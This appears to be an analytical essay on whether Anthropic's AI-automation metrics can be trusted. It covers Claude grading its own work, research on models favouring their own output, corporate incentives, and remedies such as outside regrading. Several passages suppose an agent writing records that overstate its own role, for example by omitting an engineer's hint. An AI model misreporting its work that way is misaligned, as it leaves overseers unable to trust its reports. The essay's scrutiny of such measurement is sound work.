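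Anyone with access to a model can check its benchmark score by repeating the test, or by writing similar questions and seeing whether the score holds up. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this with the Economic Index, and Anthropic also decides what counts as automation, including whether feedback loops do. Usage data are therefore easier than benchmarks for the publisher to manipulate, though harder for most other people.

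### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Claude models both gather the evidence for the R&D Automation Index and assign the grades. The most obvious worry is that Claude gives itself too much credit. This could happen even without favouritism, because agents write many of the records the grader relies on. An agent might report that it "identified and fixed the cause of the crash" without mentioning that an engineer had told it where to look. Unless the hint was recorded too, the grader would probably conclude that the agent had led the work.

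Claude could also understate its own role. Developers train models to act as helpful assistants, so a model may tend to classify the person as in charge even when that person only typed "go ahead". It might then count a two-second approval as close direction and keep the task at "collaborates".

Experiments with older models give some reason to expect that models will favour their own output when they judge it. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared models' verdicts on chatbot answers with those of human judges. GPT-4 chose its own answers about 10% more often than the human judges did, and an early Claude chose its own about 25% more often. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers, and Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to establish a bias. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more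 it preferred that text.

But those experiments tested whether models overrate the quality of their own writing, while the index measures how much of a task AI carried out. A model could be biased about one and not the other. Claude seems somewhat more likely to overstate its share of the work than to understate it, but the evidence is weak.

A constant bias would matter less for the trend than for the level. If Claude always graded a little generously, a rise from under 1% to 26% would still mean something had changed. The level matters more when people use the index to make forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Generous grading would make those forecast dates too early.

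Anthropic could measure the bias by having people regrade a random sample of tasks. The graders would need to know which parts AI did, since they are judging that, but not what grade Claude gave or which month a task came from. Hiding the month matters because people who expect automation to rise may give later tasks higher grades. Each task should have at least two graders, since people will also disagree with each other.

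The direction of the disagreements would matter, not just their number. Suppose Claude marked 104 of 400 tasks (26%) as AI-led, and people then regraded all 400 and disagreed with Claude's label on 30.

| Disagreements | Agreement with Claude | AI-led share according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks up, 15 tasks down | 92.5% | 26% |
| All 30 tasks down | 92.5% | 18.5% |
| All 30 tasks up | 92.5% | 33.5% |

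Anthropic could truthfully report 92.5% agreement in all three cases, even though the index would be about right in the first, much too high in the second and much too low in the third.

In a separate, direct test for favouritism, Anthropic could replace Claude's name in a set of records with that of another company's model and have Claude grade them again. If the grades fell, Claude would be favouring work it believed to be its own. An open-weight model could also grade the original records on Anthropic's own computers, so nothing confidential would have to leave the company.

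### Incentives in both directions

High figures are good publicity for a company that sells AI. If Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, customers may expect it to write much of theirs, and engineers may want to work where the tools are best. High figures may also attract investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR published its assessment in November, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the sale could be the largest ever. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's securities filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of its business plan. If that is right, a rising share of AI-led research would suggest that the plan is working.

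AI companies also profit when customers use more tokens than they need. ABC News reports that tokenmaxxing increased revenue at leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies therefore have little commercial reason to measure how much of their customers' use is padding, or to exclude it from their statistics.

But a high figure can also cause problems for a company. The more AI research AI does, the stronger the case for regulation may seem, and the more alarmed the public may become. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing Anthropic used to attract investors also warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

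Anthropic has another reason to prefer low figures, because its safety policy gives it extra duties once AI has doubled the pace of progress. Usage figures matter mainly for the policy's condition that AI must plausibly explain the faster pace. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy contrasts AI with factors such as extra staff or computing power, and a low AI-led share would make it easier to credit those factors instead.

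Anthropic has sometimes made the threshold seem further away than outsiders thought it was. Redwood Research disputed Anthropic's April estimate of the uplift needed to double progress, and METR thought Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the figures low, or it may have made two honest judgements about something very uncertain. The sources don't show that it acted in bad faith.

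#### The November statement

Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's securities filing from that autumn. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress, and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

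A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Cotra had gone further on 6 November, concluding from METR's public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. She reasoned that a roughly doubled pace, sustained mostly by AI, seemed to meet both of the policy's main conditions. But METR's range for the acceleration began well below a factor of two, so one could accept its findings and still doubt that progress had doubled. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

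Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the threshold had been met, but for different reasons. Cotra's reason is easier to check, because other people can examine data on past progress, at least where Anthropic hasn't redacted them. Anthropic redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's report, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. There is still a good reason for the policy to include expectations, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research behind them is over.

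We can't infer Anthropic's motives from the statement, because the company could have made the same one to impress investors, to avoid a lawsuit for leaving out something important, or to follow its policy carefully.

The threshold is also probably a weaker reason to report low figures than it sounds. According to Zinner, the policy calls for Anthropic to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems themselves, invest in security research, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. These measures take money and effort, but they don't require the company to stop training new models. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

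The pressure to report low figures would be much stronger if companies agreed to limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees advantages in this measure but also three drawbacks that a full set of rules would have to address. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models by putting more effort into that stage.

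A limit on the share of AI-led research would be even easier to get around. A lab could require a person to approve one extra step in each task, which might move much of the work from "leads" to "collaborates" without slowing the agents much. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated to slow down. If the share of AI-led research fell after such an agreement, outsiders would need to find out whether people were doing more of the research themselves or just approving more of the agents' steps.

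### Remedies

A company can limit its freedom to choose flattering definitions by publishing its definitions before it collects the data. For the R&D Automation Index, that would mean announcing the month, the rules for sampling tasks, the grading instructions and the weights. Definitions can't stay fixed forever, because an index designed for chat may measure little of importance once people have moved to agents. But a company can announce each change, and the reasons for it, before it knows how the new definition will affect the result.

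The company should also continue the old series for at least one period after changing its method, so that readers can tell whether a shift in the figures reflects a change in how people work or only the new method. When the classifier changes, the company could have the new model grade a fixed set of old tasks. If the AI-led share of those tasks rose from 26% to 31%, readers would know that the new model labels more work as AI-led and could allow for that in the next figure. Privacy rules may prevent a company from keeping customers' chats for this purpose, but it can keep its own employees' work records.

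Publishing several measures together, as Chan and colleagues recommend, also makes manipulation easier to notice, because padding, changes in grading and real automation affect the measures differently:

| Measure | Agents take over real work | Employees pad their use | A more generous model does the grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that agents use | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Share of work that AI leads | Rises | Little change | Rises |
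| Hours people spend on the delegated tasks | Fall | Little change | No change |

A company could still manipulate all three, but it would have to falsify its time records or get researchers to misreport their hours, which is much harder than choosing a favourable definition. The table is simplified, since agents could also take over work while people started spending more hours checking it.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside groups use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it uses its computing power. These estimates would be less precise than the company's own figures, but the company would have less control over them. For sensitive metrics, they propose confidential reporting. This would remove most of the incentive to exaggerate, because customers and investors would never see the figures, but companies would still have an incentive to report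 low figures to a government that might respond with new rules.

Having outsiders regrade the tasks would address the choice of definitions, changes in the classifier and any bias in favour of Claude. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to embed will monitor metrics such as its R&D Automation Index. Monitoring could mean anything from reading a monthly summary to regrading the tasks. Evaluators would learn the most if they drew their own sample from the underlying records after the month ended, so that nobody at the company could know in advance which tasks they would check.
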